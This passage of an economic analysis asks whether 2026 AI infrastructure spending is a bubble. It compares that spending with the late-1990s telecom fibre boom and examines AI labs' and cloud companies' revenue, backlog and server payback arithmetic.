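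The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, has tried to estimate the excess. *The AI investment race* (2026), by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, models a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, the paper estimates that this contest raises investment to about 1.5 times the level that would be best for society, or around three times if demand responds less to price. The estimate would be too high if AI turns out to be a market with many profitable suppliers, because the model assumes that a few will take most of the revenue.

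The industry as a whole could even lose money. Fortune (2026) reports another BIS analysis, in which competition drives up investment until the sector's total payoff after costs shrinks, and in bad scenarios turns negative. In the two-company example, the total would be negative if capacity cost each company more than $6 billion. They might still build if they would lose more by being left behind.

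### Racing and signalling

A company can spend heavily on computing capacity to win a race or to send a signal. In a race, whoever has the capacity first trains the better model or signs up the customers, so it would be just as useful if nobody else knew about it. Spending meant as a signal works only if other people notice it. A company might announce a huge data centre to persuade a rival not to build one, or to convince investors and researchers that it will be among the winners.

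OpenAI's $1.4 trillion infrastructure plan, which Nolan (2025) mentions in *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs*, was probably partly a signal to potential funders. OpenAI then expected losses through 2028, so it had to persuade others to put up much of the money before it could carry out the plan. It may also have wanted all the chips the plan called for.

A signal is more convincing when it would be expensive to fake. Fitzgerald reports that at the end of September 2026 Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These commitments are much harder to abandon than a plan announced in a press release. They would deter a rival, but a company would also sign them if it needed the capacity, so they do little to show whether it is signalling or racing.

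Comparing announcements with later spending is more useful. According to Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025), Meta said it would spend over $600 billion in three years. If those years are 2026 to 2028, Meta's guidance for 2026 leaves roughly $230 billion for each of the other two, about 65% more than the 2026 figure. A large shortfall would suggest that the announcement was partly for show, although delays or a change of plan could also cause one.

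### What executives say about it

Some executives describe their choice in terms similar to the payoff table's. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that for Google the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Google could put spare infrastructure to other uses. His statement is consistent with a race, but a company that was turning customers away would say the same, because it would lose sales by building too little.

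On the October 2026 earnings calls that Fitzgerald quotes, executives talked more about opportunity than about the danger of falling behind. Amazon's Andy Jassy called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said it might be more convenient to spread the capital spending over 25 years, but "that's not the world that we live in". The urgency could come from competitors or from customers who want capacity now. Amazon and Google expect to spend considerably more in 2027.

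Meta was more open about relying on future gains. It expected savings on Muse within a year, and also thought it highly likely that computing efficiency would keep improving quickly for another few years, which would make the product highly profitable.

Current cash flow doesn't comfortably cover the plans either. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Managers who accept this must expect later returns, but those returns could come from customers, better research or outlasting a rival.

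Fitzgerald also counted mentions of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, on the Amazon and Google calls and found none. This is evidence against research-driven spending at those two companies, but only slight, because executives talk to shareholders about what shareholders want to hear, which in October 2026 was revenue. A company whose AI was speeding up its research might also prefer to hide this from competitors.

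### Bubbles and price tests

An asset is in a bubble when its price is above its fundamental value, the cash investors can reasonably expect from it, discounted for delay and risk. By this definition Zeira's boom isn't a bubble, even though it ends in a crash, because the price always matches the best estimate at the time.

A true bubble can also survive among rational investors, as Wang and Chen (2026) explain in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*. Suppose a share with a fundamental value of $80 sells for $100, and investors require a return of 10% a year. They will pay the $20 premium only if they expect it to be worth $22 next year. If they see a 20% chance that the premium will vanish by then, it has to reach $27.50 if it survives. So the bubble has to grow quickly to keep investors holding the share.

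Economists look for this sort of growth with explosive-price tests. In simplified form, the tests estimate

Δy_t = α + βy_{t−1} + error

where y is a price or a valuation ratio and Δy_t is its latest change. If β is zero, the level of y has no effect on its next move. If β is below zero, y tends to return to normal. If β is above zero, y is explosive, and the higher it gets the faster it rises. With β at 0.05 and α at zero, a price-to-sales ratio of 10 would tend to rise by 0.5 in the next period, and a ratio of 20 would tend to rise by 1.

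The SADF (supremum augmented Dickey-Fuller) test repeats this estimate over longer and longer stretches of data, all starting from the same date, and keeps the strongest sign of explosive growth. GSADF, the generalised version, also varies the starting date, which makes it better at finding several booms in one series. Analysts can use either test to identify when explosive growth began, and can run it during a boom.

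These tests can't show why the price exploded, because a positive result is about as likely in a well-informed boom as in a foolish one. Wang and Chen warn that explosive fundamentals would produce the same result, and a takeoff would be an extreme case of these. Testing the ratio of price to sales removes some ordinary growth, but the ratio would also explode if investors correctly foresaw a takeoff that hadn't yet affected sales.

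Comparing different markets has a similar problem. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, found that share prices had run far ahead of the pricing of AI firms' debt. Shareholders may be too optimistic, but a small chance of a takeoff could also explain the gap. It could raise share prices a lot and hardly affect the debt, because shareholders keep the extra profit if a company does spectacularly well, while lenders receive the same interest.

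### Published bubble gauges

Wang and Chen propose a five-part framework because no single test settles the matter. An analyst first works out how exposed each company is to AI, then estimates its fundamental value, tests its share price for explosive growth, measures hype and share issuance, and checks whether its capex can pay for itself. The analyst then labels each part of the industry as a buildout, boom, bubble risk or fragile bubble.

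The framework's best feature is that it treats chipmakers, cloud companies, labs and application start-ups separately, since one can be overpriced while another isn't. But Wang and Chen set no numerical boundaries between the labels, so two analysts could label the same evidence differently. They also don't run the tests themselves. Their conclusion that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics" is a reasonable reading of other people's evidence.

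The analyst Azeem Azhar offers a clearer rule, based on a dashboard that Nolan describes. It has five gauges: economic strain, industry strain, revenue momentum, valuation heat and funding quality. Each can be green, amber or red. At most one red means a boom, two mean caution, and three or more mean a bubble. In November 2025 only industry strain was red, because AI revenue covered about a sixth of investment. That gauge had turned red partly because Azhar switched from revenue forecasts to actual figures for the past twelve months.

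A fixed rule makes it harder to explain away bad news, but counting red gauges gives each one the same weight and treats them as separate evidence, even though they overlap. A drop in revenue growth would worsen both revenue momentum and industry strain, and lenders would probably notice too, so one event could turn three gauges red. A lab in the early months of a takeoff might also look terrible on this dashboard, because it would be spending heavily on research that hadn't yet earned anything.

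The Brookings article suggests watching six indicators: investment, construction times for data centres, adoption, the price of AI products, competition and public trust. These are sensible for an investor to follow, but the article gives no thresholds, and some of the indicators could fit either explanation. It treats high prices as good news because they bring in revenue, but falling prices might mean that better algorithms had made AI cheaper to run, which is one expected effect of automated research.

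Some writers are much more confident. In *Russell's Teapot*, Storm (2026) cited four red flags in April as signs that the AI bubble had peaked: cash shortages at AI firms, a price war, trouble in private credit, and a stagnating economy with high inflation. Two quarters later, the hyperscalers' capex was at a record. This shows that such flags are a poor guide to when spending will start to fall, though it doesn't refute Storm, since prices can be too high for years.

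### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that interest rates can be used to measure beliefs about AI without relying on the prices of AI companies. They define transformative AI as AI that either makes the economy grow extraordinarily fast or causes human extinction. The prospect of either sudden wealth or extinction gives people less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest.

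A standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here ρ measures impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no extinction risk, the interest rate is 3% if expected growth is 2%, and 11% if expected growth is 10%. So if investors were confident that transformative AI would arrive within thirty years, long-term real rates should already be well above normal.

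The g in this formula is the growth that people expect, and they can be wrong. Rates would rise if investors expected a takeoff that never happened, and would stay the same if a lab's research sped up without anyone outside the lab knowing. Rates also move for other reasons, such as government borrowing. In Caballero's model, a temporary burst of optimism about AI raises the real interest rate by itself, because it increases investment demand.

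The same difficulty affects the bubble gauges and price tests. Suppose two labs have equally enthusiastic investors and order the same number of chips, but only one has AI that speeds up its research. Their share prices, financing and the interest rates they face could be identical. An observer would have to measure the research to tell them apart.

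## What happened in the telecom fibre boom, and what could observers have seen?

In the late 1990s, American telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to fill it. Traffic roughly doubled every year, much faster than on any other communications service, but many of the companies still went bankrupt. Much of their spending was expectation-driven, even though they had real customers whose internet use was growing.

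### From deregulation to bankruptcy

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local and long-distance telephone markets in the US to new competitors. At the end of that year, the long-distance carriers had about 2.9 million miles of fibre, according to Kraushaar's *Fiber Deployment Update*, an annual survey by the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). That total counts every strand in a cable separately, and the cables ran along about 107,000 miles of route.

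New carriers such as Qwest, Williams and Level 3 built national networks to compete with AT&T, MCI and Sprint. Richards (1999), in *are you heading for BANDWIDTH BLOAT?*, quotes estimates from the research firm KMI that carriers installed less than half a million kilometres of fibre a year in 1993 and 1994, but 2.7 million in 1998. Cost estimates vary with what they include. In June 2001 Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* put worldwide spending on new networks at $35 billion over two years. Internet News' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the cost of the fibre laid over four years at more than $90 billion, and telecom companies' debts at $650 billion.

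Technology shares peaked in March 2000, and the price of network capacity then collapsed. A fast line between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures the Richmond Fed took from the research firm TeleGeography. Few carriers with large debts could survive an 89% fall in prices. 360networks filed for bankruptcy in June 2001 and Global Crossing in January 2002. WorldCom's filing in July 2002 was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

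By that year there had been more than 60 bankruptcies in the industry, according to *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* in Communications of the ACM. Noam (2006) estimates that telecom shares lost $4 trillion in value worldwide, and reports that network companies halved their capital investment.

### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

Much of this spending was based on the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Dreazen, in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced the claim to UUNET, a WorldCom subsidiary that ran one of the main internet backbones, the long-distance lines that connect smaller networks. In 1997 the software company Inktomi quoted UUNET's chief scientist giving this growth rate. The Commerce Department repeated it in 1998, as did the FCC, and WorldCom was the only source for both.

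People familiar with UUNET told Dreazen that the company routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom later conceded that traffic had rarely, if ever, grown so fast, but maintained that the number had always described the capacity of its backbone. This may have been an honest mistake. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied internet traffic, described a published exchange in which an engineer asked WorldCom's John Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, apparently without either man noticing. Either way, the mistake was dangerous because it let carriers treat the growth of their own networks as proof that they needed to build more.

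The claim had also once been roughly true. Backbone traffic rose from 16 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month in December 1994 to about 1,500 two years later, as web browsers brought the internet to the general public. But the National Science Foundation, which had measured traffic carefully, stopped running the backbone in 1995. Most of the companies that took over published no statistics, and CAIDA, an internet measurement group, said in 2001 that there had been no real data since the handover.

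Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, a colleague at AT&T Labs, pieced together the available evidence on Internet traffic. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, October 1998) estimated that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) extended the series to the end of 2000. The table compares their estimates with what the 100-day claim would have implied from the end of 1997.

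| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500-4,000 | 2,500-4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000-8,000 | 31,000-50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000-16,000 | 390,000-630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000-35,000 | 4.9-7.9 million |

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold in three years (1,095 days, or 10.95 doublings), while traffic that doubles every year grows only eightfold. If a carrier began with a full network and expanded it to match the claimed 100-day doubling, but its traffic doubled yearly, the network would be 0.4% full after three years.

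Anyone could have tested the claim without a carrier's records. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from its well-measured level in late 1994, each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving about 5 million bits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Odlyzko pointed out in *Internet growth* that most people were using modems that managed at most 28,000 bits a second, typically for less than an hour a day. By about the end of 2000, other analysts had also published much lower growth rates. J. P. Morgan and McKinsey estimated close to 100% a year, partly from Coffman and Odlyzko's work, and the consultancy RHK estimated 200%.

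Many people in the industry also believed that users would fill any capacity they got. In 1998 Jack Grubman, an analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, compared bandwidth to an attic: "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used." That May the British academic network, JANET, doubled the capacity of its link to America and reported brisk use of the new line in a press release, with afternoon traffic above 80 of the available 90 megabits a second. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. Average weekday use of the link fell from just under 60% of capacity to between 31% and 37%. The afternoon figures in the press release were probably brief peaks.

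### How supply got so far ahead

Misjudging the internet's growth led to a second mistake, which was to apply that growth rate to the whole long-distance network. According to Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, ordinary phone calls used 45% of the network's bandwidth at the end of 1997, and their volume was growing by 10% a year. Private lines and other business data services used another 45% and were growing by 40%. The internet used only 10%, though its traffic was doubling yearly. If each kept to its own rate, total demand after four years would be

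0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 4

times what it had been. Odlyzko's figure for actual growth in demand over those four years is also about four times. Had the internet's part doubled every 100 days instead, total demand would have grown about 2,500 times.

Odlyzko estimates that the long-distance network's potential capacity rose about 500-fold over the same period. Carriers laid enough cable to increase the miles of fibre fivefold. Equipment makers also improved wavelength multiplexing, which sends many colours of light down one strand, each carrying its own data. This raised each strand's capacity about 100-fold. Someone who believed the 100-day claim would have expected a shortage even after all this building, but potential capacity grew more than 100 times as much as demand.

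By late 2002 one strand of fibre could carry 800 billion bits a second, in 80 channels of 10 billion each. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* reports Odlyzko's estimate that all US backbone traffic averaged less than half that. One strand couldn't have carried all the traffic, because it was going to different places, but the comparison shows how much carriers had underestimated the capacity of their equipment.

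Carriers laid far more strands than they initially needed because the strands were cheap. Most of the cost was digging the trench and buying the right to dig it. Qwest and Williams put about 96 strands in each long-distance cable, and Metromedia put 432 in its cable from New York to Washington. Carriers also commonly buried empty pipes, called conduits, so they could add cable later without digging again.

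An analyst in Light Reading's *Solution for the Fiber Glut* estimated that lighting a strand, meaning installing equipment at each end to send data through it, cost 10 to 20 times as much as the unlit fibre. *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001) reports Qwest's estimate that it cost one to two times as much as laying the fibre. The two estimates are compatible if Qwest's figure for laying fibre included the trench. Either way, carriers could postpone a large part of the spending until customers appeared, so it was sensible to leave most strands in a new cable dark.

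Building the same route repeatedly was harder to justify. About 40 companies had internet backbones, many with parallel lines between the same big cities. A consultant quoted by Light Reading counted 16 to 18 large carriers and thought a national market could support four or five. But when Hogendorn (2003), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, separated the routes carriers owned from those they shared through swaps and leases, much less duplicate entry remained. Hogendorn also found evidence that carriers had expanded their total mileage to pre-empt rivals.

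Global Crossing forecast demand correctly but still failed. It planned its Atlantic cable assuming that traffic would double each year, according to Odlyzko, quoted in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* (Magorian, 2023). Its managers also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. But rivals, encouraged by the much higher growth rates that everyone else was quoting, did get them, and prices collapsed. The shipowners in Greenwood and Hanson's study underestimated their competitors in the same way.

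### Utilisation: full networks, then empty ones

In 1998 and 1999 the evidence on utilisation mostly pointed to a shortage. The FCC surveyed how much of each carrier's fibre was lit. At the end of 1996 the share was 53% for AT&T and 69% for WorldCom. The FCC published its end-of-1998 figures in September 1999, so investors could follow this measure with a delay of about eight months. In September 1998, Channel Futures' *Fiber Buildout Boom Continues* quoted an industry source who said some networks were running at "frightening levels of capacity". KMI told Richards in early 1999 that some carriers had lit 70% to 80% of their fibre.

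These figures were falsely reassuring. The FCC counted a strand as lit whether it carried one wavelength or eighty, so multiplexing could greatly increase capacity while the lit share stayed the same. The figures also described networks already in use, while most of the coming glut was still under construction. Carriers probably were short of capacity in 1999, and they were sincere when they told analysts about it, but that didn't show whether they would be short in 2001.

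People discussed a possible glut during the boom. An RHK analyst told Richards that the building cycle would probably end in 2001 or 2002, which was right. But the analyst also said "we don't really see a glut" and thought people would find a use for any temporary excess. Williams's head of sales pointed out that sceptics had predicted a glut for 1998 and it hadn't come. That failed warning made the next one easier to dismiss. *The Wall Street Journal* began writing about a glut in late 2000, according to Brown's *WSJ fiber stories off the mark*, which attacked the *Journal*'s stories.

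Soon afterwards people began quoting surprisingly low figures for how much of the fibre was in use. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001), Hardy's *Is too much fiber not enough?* (2002) and Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* explain several of them. The figures measure quite different things, as the table shows.

| Figure | What it counts | Estimated by | Reported by |
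|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Average traffic as a share of available US capacity, 2001 | Merrill Lynch | Lightwave |
| 10.7% | The same for 2002, but including capacity reserved for breakdowns | Merrill Lynch | Hardy |
| 35% | Share of carriers' fibre that was lit | Merrill Lynch | Hardy |
| 2.7% | Share of installed US fibre in use, 2002 | TeleGeography | Dreazen |
| 10% of 10% | Share of channels lit, on the one strand in ten that carried traffic | TeleGeography | Laser Focus World |
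| 5-15% | Traffic as a share of fully equipped internet backbone capacity | RHK | Laser Focus World |
| 70% or more | Peak demand as a share of lit capacity, on 14 of 22 busy routes, 2001 | TeleChoice | Compound Semiconductor |

Journalists often confused these measures. Internet News reported that only 2.6% of the fibre laid in four years was in use, based on a Merrill Lynch estimate that compared traffic with capacity. The Deseret News wrote that only 5% of fibre was active, without giving a source. Seven months later, The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) reported that an estimated 95% lay dark. Hardy suggests that people accepted the 5% partly because it was close to Merrill's 3%, even though Merrill estimated that 35% of fibre was lit.

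Most network capacity is also normally unused, because networks need room for busy periods and breakdowns. Average use was about 15% between 1985 and 1990. Merrill's 3% therefore implied about five times as much capacity as usual for the traffic, and some of the unused 97% was normal spare capacity. Once the bank counted the reserved capacity, it put the average for 2000 at 6.6%, a little under half the normal level.

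Fibre makers used the same figures to predict a shortage. OFS estimated that peak traffic was ten times the average, so it multiplied Merrill's 10.7% utilisation figure by ten and concluded that carriers would need 107% of their capacity by the winter of 2002. Merrill's analysts thought that peaks were five or six times the average, which would put peak use at 54% to 64% of capacity. OFS had fibre to sell, and the shortage didn't arrive. But few outsiders could measure the ratio of peak to average traffic, so the utilisation figure alone could support either view.

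Prices were better evidence because they reflected what buyers would pay for one more line, but they too were ambiguous at first. The Williams executive told Richards that supply was limited, demand was high and prices were spiralling downward, and that the market "makes no economic sense". Prices can fall without a glut when better equipment makes each line cheaper to provide. Better equipment was no longer a convincing explanation in 2001, when the price of a line across the country fell by two-thirds in a year and carriers were going bankrupt.

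### Revenue, and revenue from swaps

Revenue figures could have raised doubts earlier. Coffman and Odlyzko put American internet revenue in 2000 at under $25 billion, compared with about $300 billion for the whole telephone industry. WorldCom's revenue from connecting businesses to the internet rose 56% that year, from $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion. If its traffic had doubled over the year, revenue per unit of traffic would have fallen by 22%. If traffic had doubled every 100 days, revenue per unit would have fallen by almost 88%, more than the Los Angeles to New York price fell in the first year of the crash. This is only a rough check, because customers paid for the size of their connection rather than for each byte. The figures for 2000 also came out after share prices had peaked.

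Growing revenue was also falsely reassuring, because the industry had built far too much even though its revenue kept rising through the crash. According to Odlyzko, total revenue from telecom services was still growing afterwards, with mobile phones booming, while equipment makers' sales collapsed.

Some of the revenue was also misleading. Carriers had long exchanged capacity, since swapping lines on different routes is cheaper than each carrier building both. Suppose two carriers each sell the other a 20-year right to use capacity for $100 million. Neither ends up with more cash. But if a carrier books the whole sale at once and spreads the cost of its purchase over 20 years, it reports $100 million of revenue, $5 million of cost and $95 million of profit in the first year.

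In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Qwest of improperly booking more than $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002, including revenue from capacity swaps and equipment sales. Qwest paid $250 million to settle without admitting or denying the charges. Global Crossing spread most such revenue over the life of the contracts in its official accounts, but counted the cash immediately in the unofficial measures it promoted to investors.

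The worst of the swapping came in late 2000 and 2001, when ordinary sales were falling short of the companies' targets. An outsider looking for it in early 2000 would have found much less, and most of that would have looked like ordinary business.

### Loans from the equipment makers

Lucent, the largest American maker of telecom equipment, lent carriers money to buy its products. By September 2000 it had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, and its Canadian rival Nortel had committed several billion more. A supplier that lends a customer $100 million to buy its equipment can report $100 million of sales straight away, but if the customer can't repay, the loss comes years later. Some suppliers of AI chips have similar arrangements with their customers.

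In 1998, for example, Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, leaving Lucent with large losses. In 2004 the SEC accused Lucent of improperly booking about $1.1 billion of revenue in its 2000 financial year, partly by promising customers credits and other benefits outside the written contracts.

Investors could have known about the lending by early 2000, because Lucent disclosed its total commitments in its annual reports. But they couldn't see the side promises, or how many borrowers depended on raising new money to keep up their payments. While bond investors were still eager to lend to carriers, few borrowers defaulted, which made the loans look safe. Internet News counted $14 billion of telecom bond defaults in the first half of 2001, when the boom was already over.

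The loans were a useful warning of how much damage a downturn would do, but weaker evidence about demand. A supplier might lend to a sound young company that banks don't yet understand, and that loan would look the same in its accounts as one to a company with no prospect of filling its network.

### Executives who sold their shares

In April 2007 a jury convicted Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, on 19 counts of insider trading for selling about $52 million of shares in April and May 2001. Prosecutors showed that colleagues had warned him that Qwest would struggle to meet its public forecasts, because it was relying on one-off sales of capacity while its regular business grew too slowly. An appeals panel overturned the conviction in 2008, but the full court restored it in 2009.

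The jury also acquitted Nacchio on 23 counts that covered sales earlier in 2001. Jurors had the company's internal documents and weeks of testimony, and they convicted him over only some of his sales. Outsiders had only the forms that executives must file when they trade, which gave dates, prices and quantities but not what the seller knew. At the time, executives could file these forms on paper as late as the tenth day of the following month.

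All of the sales that led to Nacchio's conviction came more than a year after the market peaked. Executives at other companies had begun selling heavily before then. Gary Winnick, Global Crossing's founder, sold more than $700 million of shares before the company collapsed, and prosecutors never charged him. But founders and executives of successful companies also often sell in a boom to spread their risk, since most of their wealth is in one company's shares. In early 2000, their sales were therefore a poor guide to which companies would fail. An executive's decision to keep their shares was equally weak evidence that a company was safe, because many executives believed the traffic forecasts too.

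An observer in early 2000 would have learned most from Coffman and Odlyzko's traffic estimates, which had been public for over a year. Traffic growth was supposed to justify the spending, and they estimated it at about 100% a year, far below the 1,500% implied by doubling every three months. To believe them, an observer would have had to trust two researchers with patchy data over the largest backbone operator, the Commerce Department and the FCC. Even then, an investor could not have used the estimates to predict when the boom would end.

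### What became of the fibre

The usual account is partly right that internet traffic eventually grew to use the network, so that everyone else benefited from the investors' losses. Creditors and new owners took over networks for much less than they had cost to build, and customers got cheap long-distance capacity. In 2001 Coffman and Odlyzko expected supply and demand to come roughly into balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling.

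Much of the fibre may never have carried any traffic, however. From talking to people in the industry, Odlyzko has the impression that a lot of the fibre from around 2000 stayed unlit because better fibre came on the market. Carriers did pull newer cable through some of the empty conduits. Odlyzko would like better data on this, which would also help anyone who uses the episode as a precedent. Communications of the ACM reported around 2013 that much of the old capacity was still unlit, though nobody knew how much. Meanwhile, companies had laid 19 million miles of new fibre in the United States in 2011, the most since 2000, partly to reach places that the first boom had missed.

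AI chips would be harder than fibre to leave idle until demand caught up, because they have shorter useful lives. Suppose an industry builds eight times the capacity it needs and demand then doubles every year. The excess would last three years. That is at most 12% of the life of fibre, which carriers designed to last 25 years or more, but half of the six-year life that Google assumes for servers.

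A dark strand also costs little to lay beside the others and needs no electricity or equipment until someone lights it. Chips are expensive, and a company has to pay for them whether or not customers ever use them. Having only 10% of chips in use would therefore be much worse than having only 10% of strands lit. The buildings and power connections are more like the trenches and conduits and may still be useful after a bust, but many of the chips inside would probably be obsolete by then.

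## Does the revenue justify the spending, and would that show a takeoff?

Telecom revenue kept growing through the fibre crash, so rising sales at AI companies don't by themselves show that their spending will pay off. The sales also have to cover the cost of the chips before the chips become obsolete. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 as a step towards selling shares to the public, contains some of the best evidence on this.

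### Two labs' accounts

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.286 billion, 14 times the $1.163 billion of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its compute and infrastructure expense rose much less, from $2.334 billion to $8.945 billion. Its revenue per dollar of that expense therefore rose from 50 cents to $1.82.

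Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.748 billion, but $72.388 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Investors can exchange these for shares, so when Anthropic's value rises, it must record the increase in its obligation to them as an expense, even though it pays no cash. The operating loss, which excludes this expense, was $693 million.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the half-year. Customers paid almost seven times that. At least $6.5 billion of the compute expense must have gone on something else, presumably mostly on developing models. Present sales clearly justify the compute that served customers. They also brought in enough to pay for the rest, but we can't tell from them why Anthropic wanted it.

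The table compares Anthropic's two latest quarters with OpenAI's. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue and operating results, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives its margins. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (凤凰网, 2026), which relays reports by Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*.

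| | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 | OpenAI, Q2 2026 | OpenAI, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Operating result | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn | −$10.1bn | −$10.9bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. A company that pays extra for compute at short notice probably needs it now, which counts against the idea that Anthropic is only buying for a distant future. But this doesn't show whether customers or researchers needed the machines.

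OpenAI is in a different position. It spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in, although its revenue was about 2.6 times what it had been a year earlier, even after what *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls aggressive price cuts. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) points out that the losses in the table are adjusted figures. Such figures usually leave out costs such as share-based pay. If investors lost confidence, OpenAI would have to cut spending even if every customer stayed, so a large part of its spending is driven by expectations.

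### Revenue, run rate and backlog

People quote three numbers for a company's sales. Recognised revenue is what the company has earned by delivering its service over a given period. An annualised run rate is revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. Contracted backlog is what customers have agreed to pay for services they haven't yet received.

Run rates and recognised revenue differ widely when sales grow this fast. OpenAI's $10 billion quarter equals $40 billion a year, but its run rate at the end of September was about $50 billion because it was selling more by then than in July. Anthropic's run rate reached $47 billion in May (Fortune, 2026), but it recognised $16.3 billion of revenue in the whole first half. Both figures can be right, but a run rate assumes that the latest sales will repeat for a year, and most of Anthropic's customers haven't promised that.

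About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's contracted backlog in June was about $10.8 billion, less than one quarter's sales, while its own purchase commitments total hundreds of billions. A lab can pay for its long contracts with a cloud company only if its own customers or investors keep paying, so those contracts may make the cloud company's backlog look safer than it is.

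### One customer's money, several companies' revenue

Adding up revenue across the industry exaggerates how much outside customers spend. Suppose a law firm pays an application company $100 for a tool that checks contracts. The application company buys $50 of model use from a lab through a cloud company's marketplace. The cloud company keeps a $10 commission from that $50, and the lab pays it another $20 for computing.

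| | Revenue if the lab books the full $50 | Revenue if the lab books only its share | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $100 | $50 |
| Lab | $50 | $40 | $20 |
| Cloud company | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Total | $180 | $170 | $100 |

The three companies report $170 or $180 of revenue between them, but the law firm spent only $100. Value added, which is each company's revenue minus what it pays the others, gives the right total. The companies' accounts rarely contain enough detail for an outsider to calculate it.

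Anthropic and OpenAI book revenue in these two different ways. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers itself the principal in sales through cloud partners, the party responsible to the customer for the service. It therefore books the full price and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI books only its own share of some such sales. Part of the gap between their revenues therefore comes from this accounting difference, which doesn't affect either company's profit in dollars.

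The cloud companies' revenue also overlaps with the labs'. Anthropic rents computing from both AWS and Google Cloud, so part of what its customers pay is counted again in their revenue. AWS took in $33.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so growth of 39% puts it at about $46 billion a year later. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from $15.2 billion over the same period.

Some of this money may come from investors rather than customers. If the law firm paid only $30 for its tool and investors covered the application company's losses, the lab and the cloud company would book the same revenue as before.

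### How much the chips have to earn

Revenue recurs every year, whereas a company buys a server once and uses it for several years, so comparing this year's sales directly with this year's capex is misleading. A better method is to treat the purchase like a loan that the servers have to repay. If servers cost P, last n years and earn the same amount each year, and investors require a return of r, the servers must earn

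A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

a year after running costs such as electricity. With r at 10%, $100 billion of servers would have to earn the following amounts.

| Useful life | Required earnings per year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $40bn |
| 4 years | $32bn |
| 5 years | $26bn |
| 6 years | $23bn |

AWS's $51.1 billion of capital spending in the third quarter is a rough test case. If all of it went on servers, they would have to earn $11.7 billion a year if they last six years, or $20.5 billion a year if they last three.

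AWS's quarterly sales rose by about $12.9 billion over the past year, an average of $3.2 billion per quarter. Each quarter's growth therefore added about $12.9 billion to annualized sales. If running costs took a third of this, a share chosen only for illustration, the remaining $8.6 billion a year wouldn't be enough to pay for a quarter's purchases at either lifespan.

If AWS grows by 40% next year, the low end of Jassy's forecast, each quarter will add an average of $18.4 billion to annual sales, leaving $12.3 billion after running costs. That would just about pay for the servers if they last six years, but not if they last three. So AWS's recent growth justifies a good part of what it is buying, but justifying the rest depends on the growth Jassy forecasts.

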